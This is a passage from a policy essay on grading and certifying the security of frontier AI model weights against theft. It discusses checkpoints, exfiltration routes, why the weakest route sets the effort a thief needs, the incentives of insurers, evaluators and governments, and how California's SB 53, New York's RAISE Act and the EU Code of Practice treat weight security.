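| Expiry | six months after the trials, or sooner if the developer moves or copies the weights | judged |

The first field mentions checkpoints, which are copies of a model's state that developers save repeatedly during training so that they can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. A certificate that covered only the finished file could leave out many earlier copies that are nearly as good.

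The threshold of 30 gigabytes is roughly a quarter of the weights, compressed 16-fold, which by RAND's warning might be enough to be dangerous.

The attack in Trial 2 succeeded because the egress limit covered only the main network. IAPS lists three ways for weights to leave a data centre: the main network, the management network that administrators use to control the machines, and covert channels. The certificate reports the successful attack as well as the repair, because a developer that overlooked one exit may have overlooked another. Trial 3 is only weak reassurance because it is a single clean test.

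### What an assessor can measure

A data hall is the part of an AI developer's security most like a vault. A team can try to break in while an observer times how long the doors hold and how soon the guards arrive. The owner can repeat the test a year later on much the same doors.

If someone builds a tamper-resistant hardware module, the Common Criteria method would suit it, because a laboratory could destroy several copies while testing it. An assessor can calculate the effect of an egress limit exactly, but only after finding every route by which data can leave.

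Other questions, such as how well vetting works or whether the testers tried the easiest route, depend on judgement. For each, the assessors should give their evidence, record any disagreement and say what would change their minds. When it reflects their uncertainty, a range such as "between 10% and 40%" is more honest than "likely".

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's guide for developers of general-purpose AI models, already requires something like this of its signatories. Before releasing a model, they must explain to the EU's AI Office why its risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

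### Why part ratings can't be averaged

Suppose assessors know of three routes to a developer's weights and estimate the effort for each stage in person-weeks.

| Route | Getting in | Reaching the weights | Taking them out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Data hall | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Backup at a supplier | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The stages of a route add up, as long as no stolen password lets the thief skip one. But a thief needs only one route, so the effort to steal the weights is the smallest total:

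*E* = min(120, 40, 6) = 6 person-weeks

The average is about 55, which matches none of the routes. If the developer doubles the effort needed on the network route, the average rises to 95, but the thief still needs only six person-weeks. A company that wanted a better average could spend its whole security budget this way without making theft any harder.

Thieves can also combine routes. Hackers who spend 60 person-weeks reaching the weights over the network could then send an accomplice into the hall (10 person-weeks) to carry out a disk (5). The theft would take 75 person-weeks in total, so a certificate that rates the network at 120 would overstate the protection even against attackers who start there.

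The smallest total slightly understates security, because a thief who doesn't know about the backup may waste months on the network. However, a patient intruder can find the backup, or a talkative employee can reveal it. The assessors may also have missed an easier route, so six person-weeks is only an upper limit on the effort the easiest route requires. That route differs between a crime syndicate and a state, so each attacker class needs its own figure.

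Standards that cover only part of the problem can mislead in the same way. NIST's August 2026 draft covers only the computing environment. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. A perfect result against the draft would still not cover most of the second route in the table.

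### Insurers, hired testers and governments

Insurers want accurate grades because they pay when a safe that was graded too highly fails. Aviva marked down safes graded by certain laboratories, which shows that insurers will act on that interest. An insurer-backed laboratory for weight security would have the same motive, but only for losses up to the policy limit.

Suppose a theft would cost the insurer $100 million, the most its policy pays, and would cost society $5 billion. If better testing lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, it saves the insurer an average of $2 million a year and society $100 million. The insurer has no financial reason to spend more than $2 million a year on that testing. Insurers would also have few claims to learn from, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and some thefts may never be discovered.

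Private evaluators can start sooner, and some already test AI developers, but the company under test usually chooses and pays them. An evaluator that gives a client a failing result may lose that client, which is a serious loss in a market with so few. Accreditation can confirm that the testers are competent, but it doesn't change who pays them. Review by a public body, as in Common Criteria, partly solves this problem.

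Government testers don't depend on the developer's fees, and they can use classified knowledge of how other states attack. They can also take longer than the two or three months typical of commercial tests. Mitch and colleagues, in their RAND study of security regulation, describe an exercise in which CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, spent eight months attacking another federal agency. But CISA's red team lost staff in early 2025.

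A government that uses a developer's models, or sees the company as a national champion, may not want to publish a bad result.

A public body could accredit private testers and assign them to developers, government teams could carry out the attacks that private testers can't imitate, and insurers could use the results to set premiums. Each would then do the part where its incentives cause the least trouble, although the public body would need enough experts to recognize poor work by the private testers.

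### How security rules have worked elsewhere

Mitch and colleagues studied American rules that require companies to protect chemical plants, power grids, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards and government data. They found that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks. The Defense Department at first let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors lacked even multifactor login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. The health department found similar problems when it began to audit hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves.

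Outside checks can fail too. The payment card industry uses automated scanners to check businesses' networks for weaknesses. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Other schemes ran short of staff or fell behind. Between 2010 and 2023, the health department's investigative staff shrank by 30%, at one point to only 60 people, while reported breaches rose sharply. Some federal agencies used cloud services without approval because approvals took so long. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and its legal power to enforce the rules lapsed in 2023. A scheme that issued six-month certificates to AI developers would need much steadier staffing than any of these had.

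The study then sketches three possible schemes for AI:

- Congress could make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models, with fines for those that break them. Mitch and colleagues expect this to give the most security and impose the heaviest burden.
- The government could require a security authorisation from developers whose models federal agencies use. Each developer would choose its own assessor from an accredited list, so it could still pick a lenient one.
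- The industry could set up a consortium that certifies its members and publishes the results. Members would bring expertise, but the standards would probably be weaker, because a strict consortium might attract few of them.

None of these would produce quite the same thing as a vault rating. The compulsory scheme includes attack tests, but it uses them to find what needs repair. It publishes the names of developers that break the rules and does not grade the others. The consortium would publish certificates but base them on audits and scans.

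The researchers ranked the schemes by their own judgement. They had too little public data to tell which existing rules produce the best security, and they interviewed relatively few people then working at AI companies. The findings about self-assessment are better supported because they come from audits.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Two American state laws and the EU code deal with the security of weights directly.

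| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | law since September 2025 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | voluntary, but most leading developers have signed |
| Duty on weight security | publish and follow a framework that describes how the developer secures unreleased weights | the same, "in detail" | name the attackers that the defences should stop, and adopt the listed measures or equivalents |
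| Attack test | none | none | frequent red-teaming "as appropriate" |

Both state laws place this duty on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer writes its own framework, must follow it, and must not make materially misleading claims about it. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promised to stop only amateurs, and did so, would apparently comply with this part. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

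The New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's closely but allows 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Under both laws, a theft of weights counts as a serious incident only if it results in death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the laws are meant to prevent. A foreign state could therefore steal a developer's best model, and neither law would require the developer to report the theft until someone got hurt. An early New York bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have counted a theft that clearly increased the risk of critical harm.

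New York could still ask for more. The amended act gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, and the department has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

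The EU code comes closest to a vault standard, because each developer has to name the attackers it aims to stop. The developer must report to the AI Office how its defences meet that goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's, and provide any outside security reviews that confidentiality allows. The code also calls for tests of employees' integrity. But it doesn't fix the red team's size, skill or working time, or the result that counts as failure. The code's phrase "as appropriate" could mean a three-month attack or a three-day one. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

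The code is backed by the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching the Act, or restrict their models in the EU. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, which would be a good time to ask what a developer's red team actually did.

### Objections to a public grade

A published grade could help thieves choose a target. If three developers withstood 120, 110 and 15 person-weeks of attack, a thief would target the third. Assessors could reduce this risk by publishing certificates only for developers that pass, and by reporting failures to the developer and a regulator with a deadline for repairs. A thief could still suspect weakness from a missing certificate, but that would be much less useful than knowing how many person-weeks an attack took and which route it followed.

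The certificate can also leave out technical details. Under California's law, which offers a model, a developer may remove passages from its published framework to protect its security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The objection remains serious for weaknesses that take years to repair, such as a badly placed data centre.

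Developers may also design their security for the test. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules can treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. A developer that knows testers will attack the main network may neglect the suppliers' backups. The usual remedy is to define the result that counts as theft and let the testers choose how to achieve it, as European safe testers do, and to change the teams from year to year. Designing for such a test does little harm, because the only reliable way to pass is to make theft difficult. Testers would have a lot of discretion, however, so developers would need some way to appeal.

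If a regulator assigns the testing team and sets its fee, the developer can't shop for a lenient one, and the team doesn't lose money by breaking in. The regulator can also have a second team repeat some of the tests to catch generous grades, as the retest of two European safes did. The shortage of skilled teams is harder to solve. The few firms that can imitate an OC3 attacker may already advise the developers they would have to test, and barring them could leave nobody qualified.

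False confidence is the hardest risk to remove through the certificate's design. Readers would probably shorten a twelve-line certificate to "certified" within a day, just as one news report dropped RAND's "likely". Putting the limits in the same sentence as the result would help: "Ten people failed to steal this model in twelve weeks; nobody tested bribery or attacks by states." That sentence would still overstate the security of the fictional developer above, because it leaves out the second trial, in which ten people with an administrator's account needed only two weeks.
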